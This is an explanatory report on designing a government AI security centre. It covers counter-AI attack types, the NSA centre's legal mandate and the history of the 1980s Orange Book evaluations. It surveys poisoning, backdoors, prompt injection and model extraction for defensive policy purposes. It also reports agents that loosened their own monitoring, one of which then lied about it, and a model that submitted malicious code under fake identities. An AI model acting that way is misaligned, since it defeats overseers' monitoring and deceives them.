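# A government AI security centre: how to design one for counter-AI research, test-beds and secure-adoption guidance

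## What counter-AI means and what a security centre is for

An AI security centre is a government body that protects AI systems from attack. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has the fullest example. NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and sets security rules for national security systems, the government computer systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. It announced its centre in September 2023, and Congress put the centre into law in December 2024. The announcement followed an NSA study that had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*.

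An AI system consists of a model and the software around it. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training process has fitted to data. An attacker can target the data the model learns from, the inputs it receives, the outputs it returns, or the files that hold the weights and code. Ordinary cyber defences, such as passwords, patches and firewalls, protect the files but do much less for the other three targets, because attackers there often do only what any customer or member of the public is allowed to do. For example, they can send a fraud detector thousands of queries, or publish a web page that later ends up in a training set, without breaking into any system.

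*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes this taxonomy of attacks, and the 2025 edition was still the newest it listed in November 2026. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to older cybersecurity taxonomies. The statistical attacks are also harder to prevent. Cryptographers can prove that some algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. The case for most defences is therefore only that they have worked so far, and many later fail. The taxonomy cites one pair of researchers who got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another team that defeated thirteen published defences.

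### The definition in US law

American law calls these attacks counter-artificial intelligence, or counter-AI. The term means the attacks themselves, though readers used to words like "counterterrorism" may expect it to mean the defence. Congress defined it in the act that gave the NSA centre its legal footing. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has an unofficial copy of the text, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*. The definition covers techniques and procedures for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or for learning how to manipulate the system, but only if the aim is to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or of an "adjacent system".

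Extraction can mean finding out which messages a filter lets through, which records a model trained on, or what its weights are. Learning to manipulate a model means working out what change to an input or to the training data will produce the output the attacker wants. Attackers often use extraction to learn how to manipulate a system. For example, researchers beat the e-mail protection of Proofpoint, a security company, by training their own "shadow" model, studying it, and using what they learned against the real system.

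The three properties come from ordinary computer security. Confidentiality means that information stays with the people entitled to it. Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends. Availability means that users can get timely and reliable service. Attackers can damage availability in ways peculiar to AI, for instance by sending queries chosen to use as much energy or computing time as possible. Vassilev and colleagues use the same three properties, but they say "privacy" where the law says "confidentiality", and they use it to cover leaks of both training data and information about the model. The "adjacent system" matters most where a model is connected to other software. For example, an attacker may target an assistant to get into a mailbox it can read.

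The definition depends on purpose, so a university researcher who runs exactly the same queries to warn the vendor is not engaged in counter-AI. A centre that wants outsiders to attack models on its behalf needs that distinction. On a literal reading, "learn how to manipulate" covers only preparation for manipulation. The sensible reading also covers the manipulation itself, but a drafter copying the definition could say so explicitly. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Senators Warner and Tillis with the same definition word for word, came closer to doing this. Its second definition, of an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability", named data poisoning, evasion, privacy-based attacks and abuse attacks as ways to exploit one. The enacted section has no such list, so readers have to turn to the technical literature for the attacks themselves.

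### The main attacks

Data poisoning happens during training. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples, perhaps to make the model useless or to make it fail on a few chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when that pattern appears in an input. The earliest poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list were against security software. They targeted a generator of computer worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. Spam filters are exposed because they learn from incoming mail, which anyone can send. Developers who train on text from the open internet have the same exposure on a much larger scale.

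Evasion attacks change a model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. In the second half of 2020 ID.me, a company whose face recognition several US state workforce agencies used to verify claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of somebody else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had got fake driving licences past ID.me with the help of wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Laboratory attacks are more refined. Researchers have defeated a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and an attacker who can only query a model can typically fool it with fewer than 1,000 queries. But the field evidence suggests that criminals seldom use such refined methods. When researchers went through 4,600 web-page samples that a commercial phishing detector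 had marked as uncertain, they found 100 evasion attempts, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

Prompt injection is an attack on generative models, especially the large language models behind chatbots. These models receive their owner's instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so they can treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that correctly refused a request containing a forbidden word but supplied the harmful information once the user drew the word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in a web page or document that the model will read for someone else, and the user may well be the victim. Defenders have also used prompt injection against attackers.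 SecurityWeek has reported on deceptive prompts that lure attacking AI agents into decoys and dead ends, and that cut the success of their attacks by up to 91% in tests.

A privacy attack uses a model's answers to extract information about its training data. The attacker may try to reconstruct a record, learn a general property of the data, or find out whether a particular person's record was included, which is called membership inference. If a model was trained only on the patients of an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Encrypting the data during training does not solve the problem, because the information leaks later, through the finished model's answers to anyone who can query it.

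Model extraction uses the same channel, but the attacker is after the model. With enough answers, an attacker can infer something about its design or parameters, or train a substitute that behaves much like it, as the researchers who attacked Proofpoint did. Extracting the most capable models also has commercial value. Developers can "distil" a strong model by training a cheaper one on its output, and its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer, are especially useful for this. Xint, a security firm, claims that a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes let researchers move such traces between models, which could make distilling a rival model cheaper. SecurityWeek describes this as a possibility the flaw created and does not report an actual theft.

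Stealing a model's weights requires none of this subtlety. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines, outside the original developer's monitoring. An intruder who gained an administrator's account at the data centre where a company keeps a new model could copy the result of years of work in one large download. This is ordinary data theft, and the NIST index of attacks has no separate entry for it. Whether it counts as counter-AI is arguable, since copying a file is a poor fit for the phrase "extract information about" a system's characteristics. The question is less pressing because, as Lawfare notes, Congress used the following year's defence act to tell the NSA centre to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

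Supply-chain tampering happens earlier still, in the components used to build an AI system. Most organisations take pre-trained models, data and free software libraries from different sources, and an attacker who alters any of these reaches everyone who uses it. SecurityWeek reported that hackers used compromised GitHub credentials to push malicious packages to PyPI and Docker, two of the main places programmers get ready-made software. A package that steals passwords is an ordinary cyberattack, but one that quietly changes how a model behaves is counter-AI. Victims will not know at first which kind they have found, and this is one practical reason for an AI security centre to sit close to people who handle ordinary intrusions.

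### Attacks, misuse and unsafe behaviour

An AI system can be involved in harm without being attacked. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write convincing letters is misusing a system that works as designed. A medical model that gives a dangerous dose because of a flaw in its training is unsafe even though no adversary is involved. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures, including plain inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy.

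The 2024 Senate bill tried to distinguish AI safety incidents from AI security incidents in law. It defined a safety incident as an event that raises the risk that a system's operation will cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger life, health, property or the environment. It defined a security incident as an event that makes it more likely that a third party can extract information about the system, or that increases a third party's ability to manipulate it. The bill directed NIST to build a voluntary public database of both, with reporting mechanisms that could distinguish the two.

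Misuse is hard to separate from counter-AI. Developers now train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, so anyone who wants to misuse a model must first defeat those protections, which is itself an attack. The ASCII-art prompt, for example, uses a counter-AI technique for misuse. NIST's taxonomy deals with this overlap by adding misuse as a category for generative AI, alongside availability, integrity and privacy, and lists prompt injection under all four.

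Agents blur the remaining line. An agent is a model with tools that let it browse the web, run commands or change files without a person approving each step. If an agent deletes a company's records because a web page contained a hidden instruction to do so, the cause is an attack, but the company's logs will at first show only an agent doing damage. A model's own actions can also amount to an attack. SecurityWeek has reported on a model that created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub. To the people who received the code, this was a supply-chain attack, regardless of who or what wrote it. The same outlet has described two incidents inside an organisation in which agents concluded from ordinary programming instructions that they were allowed to loosen the monitoring, and one of them then answered a question about this untruthfully. Most people would call that a safety problem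 because no outsider was involved. But weaker monitoring makes manipulation by a third party easier, so under the Senate bill's wording it could also be a security incident, even if no attacker has exploited it.

A centre whose remit is counter-AI alone cannot know whether a case belongs to it until someone has found the cause, which is a large part of the work. The workable arrangement is probably to accept reports of both attacks and accidental failures and sort them afterwards, with an agreed route for passing on those that show no sign of an adversary.

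### How the NSA centre began

Before the NSA centre was set up, Congress had directed the agency to study AI in depth. One of the main findings, according to DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center*, was a need for AI security. General Paul Nakasone, the agency's outgoing director, announced the centre at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. He said AI security meant protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The phrase fits the attack classes fairly well. Poisoning makes a system learn the wrong thing, evasion and prompt injection make it do the wrong thing, and privacy attacks and extraction make it reveal what it should not. The phrase does not cover theft of weights, but Nakasone added theft and damage separately.

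Nakasone placed the centre inside NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, an unclassified facility outside the agency's gates. Companies could deal with it there without entering the secret parts of NSA. The Collaboration Center also already had the relevant contacts. According to Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023), NSA used it to work with private industry and foreign partners to harden the defence industrial base against adversaries led by China and Russia. The defence industrial base is the set of companies that design, make or maintain equipment and services for the armed forces. Nakasone reasoned that AI security is a cybersecurity responsibility and so belonged with the cybersecurity staff. Clark (2023) reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, for the Defense Department's news service,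 that much of the work already existed and the new body would consolidate it.

Clark also wrote that the centre would "oversee" the development and integration of AI in national security systems, which overstates what Nakasone announced. Nakasone described a focal point that would draw on foreign intelligence, contribute to best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, and promote secure adoption. These tasks are advisory, and none of them lets the centre stop anyone from deploying an unsafe system.

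The stated audience was limited to the owners of national security systems and the companies of the defence industrial base. US industry at large, the national laboratories, universities, the rest of the intelligence community and the Defense Department, and selected foreign governments were to help as partners. Hospitals and city governments that run AI systems were in neither group, though they face most of the same attacks.

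NSA has since become more definite about the threat. In 2023 Nakasone said the agency expected adversaries to begin exploring and exploiting weaknesses in American and allied AI systems. On the centre's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, as it stood in November 2026, NSA says it knows adversaries "are using and testing tools" against such systems. The page gives no examples or figures to support this. NSA may well have classified evidence, but outsiders, including most of the firms the centre hopes to persuade, have to take the claim on trust.

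The unfamiliar name on that page probably comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" on websites and in other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, and the statute still uses the name Artificial Intelligence Security Center.

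### What a centre can do

A body of this kind can have five functions, and the attacks above make different demands on each.

Research shows how attacks work and which defences survive a determined opponent. The best argument for it is the long record of broken defences. A test-bed is a controlled computing environment in which approved outsiders can attack and measure AI systems without harming live ones. The Senate bill of 2024 would have had the NSA centre provide one. Guidance turns results into instructions for the people who buy and run AI systems, and is the function that Congress spelled out in the statute. Threat sharing passes on what a government knows about actual attackers, such as who is trying to steal model weights and how. Model testing means attacking particular models, including unreleased frontier models (the most capable general models of their time). A June 2026 White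 House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave NSA's director a role in the secure deployment of such models.

These functions are hard to combine in one centre. Threat sharing depends on secret sources, which favours hosting it in an intelligence agency. A test-bed depends on academics who lack security clearance and want to publish. Model testing works only if companies hand over their most valuable property, and guidance is of little use unless people outside government can read it and believe it. The first decision is therefore which of the five functions to write into the mandate. That decision shapes the choice of host agency and the division of labour with bodies already working in the field, including the civilian cyber agency CISA, NIST, and NIST's model-testing arm CAISI. A designer needs to make these choices before settling the research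 programme, the terms on which outsiders use the test-bed, access to unreleased models, the form of the guidance, and how Congress will judge whether the centre is doing any good.

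## Writing the centre's mandate into law

American legislators have drafted a mandate for the NSA centre several times since 2024. They reused many of the same sentences, so the changes are fairly easy to see. The biggest difference concerns the test-bed. The Senate drafts of 2024 included one for outside researchers, the law Congress passed that December did not, and a 2026 Senate bill would restore it.

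### The drafts of 2024 and the law

The first draft of the mandate was section 5 of the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a U.S. Senate bill from Warner and Tillis. It gave NSA's director 90 days to establish a centre inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, with five functions. The centre was to offer company and university researchers a research test-bed at a subsidised price, develop guidance on defending against counter-AI, and promote secure adoption among managers of national security systems and the defence industrial base. It was also to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, the NIST office that has since become CAISI, and to take on "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate". The sponsors seem to have thought hardest about the test-bed, since two of the section's four subsections dealt only with who could use it, what they could publish, and how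 to get companies to lend their models.

The same five functions reappeared in the Senate's intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. Congress uses this yearly bill to set policy for the intelligence agencies and approve their spending. AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) dates the proposal to 3 June 2024, and its wording is almost identical to the Warner and Tillis text. The move improved the centre's chances, because a stand-alone bill needs its own floor time, while a section of a yearly bill passes with the rest of the bill. Congress passed the intelligence act in December 2024 as one division of the annual defence act, and the provision for the centre became section 6504.

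Set side by side, with section 704 of the Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 added, the texts give the centre these functions:

| Function | Secure AI Act of 2024, section 5 (bill) | Fiscal 2025, section 505 (Senate bill) | Section 6504 (law since December 2024) | Section 6504 as section 704 would amend it (Senate bill, fiscal 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research test-bed for outsiders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, including tests before deployment |
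| Guidance against counter-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promoting secure adoption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coordination with NIST | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Other functions the director chooses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security guidance for AI vendors, based on test results | No | No | No | Yes |

Congress kept the guidance, the promotion of secure adoption and the open-ended clause in the enacted section. It dropped the test-bed, all the rules about its use, and the duty to coordinate with NIST. The two named functions that survived are close to what Nakasone announced in 2023, so the act required little that NSA had not already promised. In AGORA's copy, the act also required the director to "establish" the centre within 90 days, which meant by March 2025, eighteen months after NSA had announced it.

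The act does not explain why the test-bed was left out. An official reason would belong in the joint explanatory statement that negotiators from the two chambers publish when they settle an intelligence bill. Section 6003 of U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) gives that year's statement the same standing as one from a formal conference committee. The later documents offer no reason. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* does not mention the centre. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the restored test-bed in one sentence, without explaining why the committee wants it or why it was left out before. The omission alone is therefore poor evidence that a test-bed is a bad idea,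 since negotiators also drop provisions over cost, timing or the choice of agency.

### Attempts to enlarge the mandate

Seven months after Congress wrote the centre into law, the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to add to the centre's duties. Senator Cotton, the committee's chairman, sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), whose section 607 was titled "Additional functions and requirements of Artificial Intelligence Security Center". The additions it proposed did not become part of section 6504. The amendments in the fiscal 2027 bill are still written for the original numbering, in which the open-ended clause is the third and last function, and they would make no sense if Congress had changed the list in between.

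Congress passed an intelligence act for fiscal 2026, again as a division of the defence act, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Section 6601 of that act gave the centre the separate job of writing guidance against the theft and sabotage of advanced AI. Drafting a separate section is quick, but anyone who looks up only section 6504 will miss this part of the centre's mandate.

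Section 704 of S. 4615, the Senate's bill for fiscal 2027, has the same title as section 607. It revives the 2024 test-bed proposal in mostly the same wording, with some substantive changes. Both 2024 drafts offered researchers access to companies' proprietary models, if the companies agreed, and did not distinguish between released and unreleased models. The new text, as published by the U.S. Congress, refers to "pre-deployment testing". It also changes the incentive for companies. The 2024 drafts mentioned "potential contractual incentives", but section 704 would instead require the director to share security guidance informed by the tests, so a company that lends a model could learn about its weaknesses.

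That guidance would also take the centre beyond counter-AI. It is meant partly to help vendors deal with threats to their models, which fits the existing definition. But it would also help them stop foreign actors from using the models for hacking campaigns, weapons design or surveillance, and such misuse can happen without an attack on the model. Section 704 adds this subject in a paragraph about incentives for vendors, without changing the definition of counter-AI. If legislators want the centre to work on misuse, they would do better to list it as a function, where other agencies will notice it.

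The bill has other drafting faults. The drafters added words to the 2024 sentence on model access without removing an old one, leaving the phrase "testing of to proprietary third-party models". Deleting "to" would limit this access to models that are not yet in use. If the drafters meant "testing of, and access to", researchers could also study released models. More seriously, the bill instructs the director to use infrastructure provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, as the 2024 drafts did. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is unclear which resources the director could still use.

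The Senate committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026. Senators Wyden and Heinrich, two of the three who voted against it, published their reasons. Both objected to the handling of certain classified activities, and Wyden also objected to weaker whistleblower protections and fewer Senate confirmations. Neither they nor the senators who wrote in support of the bill mentioned the centre, so the published record contains no argument for or against the test-bed. Another section of the bill would have the centre run a three-year pilot for sharing threat information with frontier developers.

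Members introduced the House's own bill, the U.S. House's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 9 July 2026. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the last action on it was a voice vote on 20 July to report it with amendments. The committee met behind closed doors, as Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported, and then released an unclassified version. In its summary, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) promises to "codify and expand the role" of the centre but does not name the new functions. The centre has been in law since 2024, so "codify" may mean moving it from a free-standing section of a yearly act into the permanent code, or the committee may have used the word loosely.

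Both bills were still pending in mid-November 2026. Their most likely route into law is the defence act for fiscal 2027, since the last two intelligence acts passed that way. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), dated 17 November, describes the defence act as under negotiation. The House had passed its version in July and staff had been reconciling the two chambers' texts since September, but a floor vote was unlikely before December. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take over in January 2027, when bills that have not passed will lapse. Supporters of the test-bed would then have to reintroduce the proposal before committees with new leaders.

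### A director's order or a statute

Nakasone announced the centre about fifteen months before Congress legislated. He did not need a vote to open it because he used people and powers that NSA already had. A director who creates a centre by order can also correct it quickly, for instance by moving staff from guidance to research when a new kind of attack appears.

If a body exists only by order, the next director can let it lapse. As Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines designated a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. The post has no basis in statute, and Federal News Network reported in July 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job. The House bill would write the post into law. CAISI's supporters want the same protection for it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House panel advanced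 Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law in June, and its backers also hope to authorise funding.

A statute protects a centre from a change of director and gives congressional committees a duty to enforce. It also gives companies considering lending the centre a model some assurance that it will still exist in a year or two. The NSA centre has this protection until at least December 2027, the earliest the director may close it.

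But an agency can ignore a statute. The act that established the centre also required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. In the explanatory statement for the following year's act, the Senate Intelligence Committee and its House counterpart complained that the group did not exist and that the intelligence community had been unresponsive to repeated inquiries. They set a new deadline of 30 days. Congress can also undo a mandate. The 2024 act codified the National Intelligence Management Council, and S. 4615 would repeal the statute codifying it.

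Committees can also give instructions in the reports and explanatory statements that accompany a bill. In the statement for fiscal 2026, they told the executive branch to comply with all the direction in both committees' earlier reports. These instructions are easier to write than a statute and easier to revise a year later. They suit a single task, such as a study or a briefing, better than the creation of an institution, because they have weaker legal force and outsiders seldom read them.

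The NSA's centre was set up by order and written into statute once it was running. This sequence seems sensible to copy because it gives legislators some experience to draw on. But the statute is most useful when it requires things the director would not or could not do alone, such as giving university researchers subsidised access, and section 6504 contains very little of that kind.

### Listed functions and discretion

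Section 6504 allows the director to add any function he or she "considers appropriate". On its face, this covers a test-bed and cooperation with NIST, so by dropping those requirements Congress left the choice to NSA. The case for such a clause is that attacks on AI change faster than Congress legislates. It also allows work that legislators cannot describe in a public text.

Listing a function lets Congress check whether the centre has done it, but only if the wording is concrete. Congress can check whether a test-bed exists, but a requirement to "promote" secure adoption is so vague that a few conference speeches could satisfy it. "Developing guidance" falls in between, since the centre has to write something, but section 6504 does not require it to publish the guidance or finish it by any date. The 90-day limit applies only to establishing the centre. Section 704 would likewise require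 a test-bed without setting a date for opening it.

Discretion also lets the agency set the terms on which it carries out a function. The Senate drafts would have let NSA restrict what test-bed users publish only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. If the director instead opened a test-bed under the open-ended clause, section 6504 would not prevent much tighter restrictions, and many academics would probably stay away.

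Lists also go out of date. The 2024 drafts would have required the centre to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed CAISI. If the duty had become law, NSA's lawyers would have had to decide whether it carried over to CAISI. The wording "NIST or any successor office" would have avoided the problem.

A good mandate probably needs a short list of concrete products with dates and an open clause for everything else. Legislators could also require the director to tell the intelligence committees when taking up a new function or dropping a listed one. Otherwise, an agency can drop a listed function and Congress may not find out until someone asks.

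### Duties without money

Congress uses an authorisation act to permit an activity and sometimes to cap its cost, and a separate appropriation to provide the money. Neither section 6504 nor section 704 specifies an amount for the centre. Under the 2024 act, the sums for intelligence activities are in a classified schedule, which goes to the appropriations committees and the President. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the centre has a generous budget or almost none.

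The same is true of the bill for fiscal 2027. The total request for the National Intelligence Program was $81.9 billion, but the details are secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee said that estimating the bill's cost was impractical because the operations are classified, but it asked the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of the unclassified provisions.

A test-bed costs more than guidance, which a small staff can write, because it needs computing equipment, secure premises and people to supervise visitors. Under section 704, other federal agencies would pay the full cost of their use, while private and academic researchers would pay less. NSA would have to cover the difference, which would grow with each researcher admitted. Without extra funds, a director could meet the duty by opening a very small test-bed and admitting hardly anyone.

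Sections 707 and 708 of S. 4615 direct the intelligence community's research agency to study certain dangers of AI "subject to the availability of appropriations". Section 704, which covers the test-bed, has no such condition, so on paper the test-bed would be the firmer duty. In practice, that may make little difference if the test-bed is never funded.

A public budget figure for the test-bed would let researchers judge whether the facility was worth planning a project around. Leaving the figure out of the bill avoids a fight over the amount and lets the director move funds as needs change, and keeping the budget secret hides the scale of the work from adversaries. These arguments are stronger for secret intelligence work than for a facility that university researchers are supposed to use. Even intelligence acts can contain public figures. The U.S. Congress included two in the 2024 act,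 $666,173,000 for the account that supports the Director of National Intelligence and $514 million for the CIA's retirement fund.

The House committee's summary promises a significant increase in funding for "expanded access and use of frontier AI models", but the unclassified bill gives no amounts. Money to buy models for analysts would not necessarily help anyone secure them. A test-bed authorised in December could also have to wait for its first funding. In November 2026 the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap funding law due to expire on 11 December, and Legal 500 considered a year-long resolution for the Pentagon a distinct possibility. Such laws normally fund existing programmes but not new ones.

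### Naming the beneficiaries

Section 6504 keeps the two audiences from 2023 for promoting secure adoption, the managers of national security systems and the defence industrial base. It names no audience for the guidance against counter-AI, so NSA could write that guidance for everyone who runs an AI system or only for the same two groups. The test-bed provisions name private and academic researchers and other federal agencies, and section 704 adds AI vendors as recipients of guidance. None of these provisions mentions hospitals, city governments or allied countries.

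Naming a few groups helps a small centre decide whom to serve first. It also fits NSA's powers, which do not include setting security rules for hospitals, and could help the centre avoid political objections. Five Republican senators, including Cotton, attached a statement to the committee's report complaining of "mission creep into purely domestic activities" by intelligence bodies. Their examples were a Homeland Security office and the National Counterterrorism Center, but an NSA centre that used its open-ended clause to advise city governments might attract the same complaint.

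On the other hand, a narrow list does not match the way AI is sold. A defence contractor and a hospital may use the same commercial model and free software libraries, so the same guidance could protect both. Publishing it costs little more than sending it to contractors, but each additional user of individual advice or a test-bed takes up staff time or computing power. The most practical wording would therefore name priority groups for individual services and require the centre to publish its unclassified guidance.

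## Choosing the agency that hosts the centre

A government can put an AI security centre in its signals-intelligence agency, as the United States did, or in a civilian cyber agency, a standards body or a separate institute. The choice affects five things, and no host does well on all of them: what the centre knows about attackers, whom it can hire, whether companies and researchers will deal with it, how much it can publish, and whether its host has its own reasons to leave some flaws unfixed.

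| | Signals-intelligence agency (such as NSA) | Civilian cyber agency (such as CISA) | Standards body (such as NIST) | Separate institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | First-hand, including secret sources | Reports from victims; secret intelligence mostly through others | Little of its own | Only what agencies agree to share |
| Technical staff | Many, with clearances | Strong on incidents, fewer researchers | Good but few | Can pay market salaries if its charter allows |
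| Trust of companies and researchers | Good among defence contractors, weaker among academics and foreign firms | Fairly good, unless it also regulates them | Good | Good, unless it competes with the firms it tests |
| Freedom to publish | Limited by classification | Wide | Very wide | Wide, within its contracts |
| Conflict of interest | Serious, because it exploits flaws | Small | Small, unless it borrows its experts | Depends on who pays |

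Staffing has been a problem for the standards body. When NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, was developing a public encryption standard in the 1970s, it had fewer than one person working on cryptography for every hundred at NSA. In fiscal 1990 NIST's security programme had $2.5 million, while NSA's whole budget was on the order of $10 billion, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), though this comparison exaggerates the gap because NSA's total also paid for intelligence collection. A legislator who chooses a standards body therefore has to pay for specialists or accept that it will borrow them from the intelligence agency.

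### The computer security centre of 1981

The United States faced much the same choice around 1980, over ordinary computers. The armed forces wanted machines that could hold secret files while people without clearance used them, and somebody had to judge which manufacturers' products were safe enough. NSA had the experts, but according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), it was used to protecting government communications by deciding what equipment was necessary, giving firms detailed instructions and classifying the results. Researchers with NSA grants for computer security could not name their sponsor, and NSA staff at technical meetings normally could not say where they worked.

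Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official in charge of computer security, wanted to persuade manufacturers to build security into the products they sold to everyone. Early in 1980 he began circulating a plan for a federal centre at the Bureau of Standards, funded by the Defense and Commerce departments. It would work openly but handle classified questions when necessary. In August NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, told Walker that he would go to the President to stop it. Inman then offered to support a centre inside NSA, which he had already agreed privately with Walker's superior. Walker did get the centre kept separate from the part of NSA that protected communications. It opened in 1981, and a 1982 directive called it "a separate and unique entity within the NSA".

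NSA's expertise was a good reason to put the centre there, but NSA seems to have got it because Inman refused to let another department have it.

### How the evaluations worked

The centre published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983 and a definitive version in 1985. The criteria sorted products into classes, from D for minimal protection through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C classes, users could choose who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce the government's secrecy labels, so that a program handling secret data could not write it where an uncleared person could read it. A1 added a formal proof that the design was consistent with a mathematical model of security, though not that the code matched the design.

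Officials from the centre told the National Research Council that an evaluation had five phases. First, the manufacturer submitted a proposal, which the centre used to estimate how many staff it would need. Second, evaluators followed the product's development and commented on it, but avoided giving advice, partly for legal reasons. This phase usually ended six to eight months before release. Third, they analysed the design in depth and wrote an initial report. Fourth, they tested the finished product, including by trying to break in, and added it to a list of evaluated products if it passed. The fifth phase covered later versions of C2 and B1 products, so that manufacturers did not have to start again after each update.

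The government paid for the evaluations, but the centre's budget did not grow when more manufacturers applied. The centre therefore could not fit its work to their release dates, and results could arrive years after a product went on sale. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a Defense Department network, spent five years in evaluation before it got its A1 rating in 1991. Yearly figures in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, with no more than four in any year before 1992. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher, the classes that interested the centre most.

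### Why manufacturers lost interest

Some of the trouble came from the way the centre was run. Its staff, who made the final decisions on what the criteria meant, seem to have been largely recent graduates with little experience of building complex systems. IBM had reason to expect a C2 rating for RACF, its access-control product, because an early draft of the criteria had used RACF as an example of that class, but in 1984 it got the lower C1 rating. People at the time blamed the lack of a control to stop new files from containing remnants of deleted ones. By the mid-1980s evaluators were also demanding far more design documentation for C2 and B1 products than the Orange Book called for. Manufacturers hired people to write it, mainly to satisfy the evaluators.

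Lipner is not neutral, since he managed a high-security project at Digital Equipment that the company cancelled in 1990. But he also draws on a discussion forum with more than 2,500 entries, which evaluators and manufacturers shared. In one entry from March 1988, "security relevant" means anything that evaluators feel may be relevant to security.

Secrecy and export controls did further damage. The software for producing A1 proofs became subject to export controls once the centre endorsed it. Walker complained to NSA's managers that their staff were killing technologies they ought to promote. Digital Equipment expected the controls on B3 and A1 systems to reduce its sales even in close NATO allies. MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that one motive for such controls was that good security in an adversary's computers could hamper American intelligence gathering. A civilian host would have faced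 the same export law but might have argued harder against it. The centre also accepted only American manufacturers, which encouraged European governments to create rival schemes.

Other causes had little to do with which agency hosted the centre. Honeywell's first A1 system sold fewer than 30 copies, and the company's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to the market for a B3 product. Commercial customers did not want secrecy labels, and government buyers often waived their own security requirements. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the criteria were also written for standalone computers. In 1991, the evaluated versions of rated computers all lacked network software, so connecting a rated computer to a network could void its rating.

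Demand for C2 products grew after a 1987 policy required C2 systems in agencies that handled national security information. Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994. But in the late 1990s, independent researchers looking for flaws showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the centre's successor scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit did not justify the cost.

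An AI centre would run into the timing problem sooner, because developers now replace models within months. The warning signs would be a growing queue, reports on models nobody uses any more, and companies that stop submitting new models.

### From the 1984 directive to the Computer Security Act

In 1977 a presidential directive split responsibility for protecting communications between NSA, which took classified and national security information, and a Commerce Department office, which took the rest. The split caused confusion, and in September 1984 the Reagan administration reversed this policy with National Security Decision Directive 145, which required federal agencies to protect unclassified as well as classified information in their computers. The directive also gave the 1981 centre, which became the National Computer Security Center, a role in civilian government and, to a limited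 extent, in business. In late 1985 NSA merged computer security with its older communications work, and the centre began to lose the independence that Walker had won for it.

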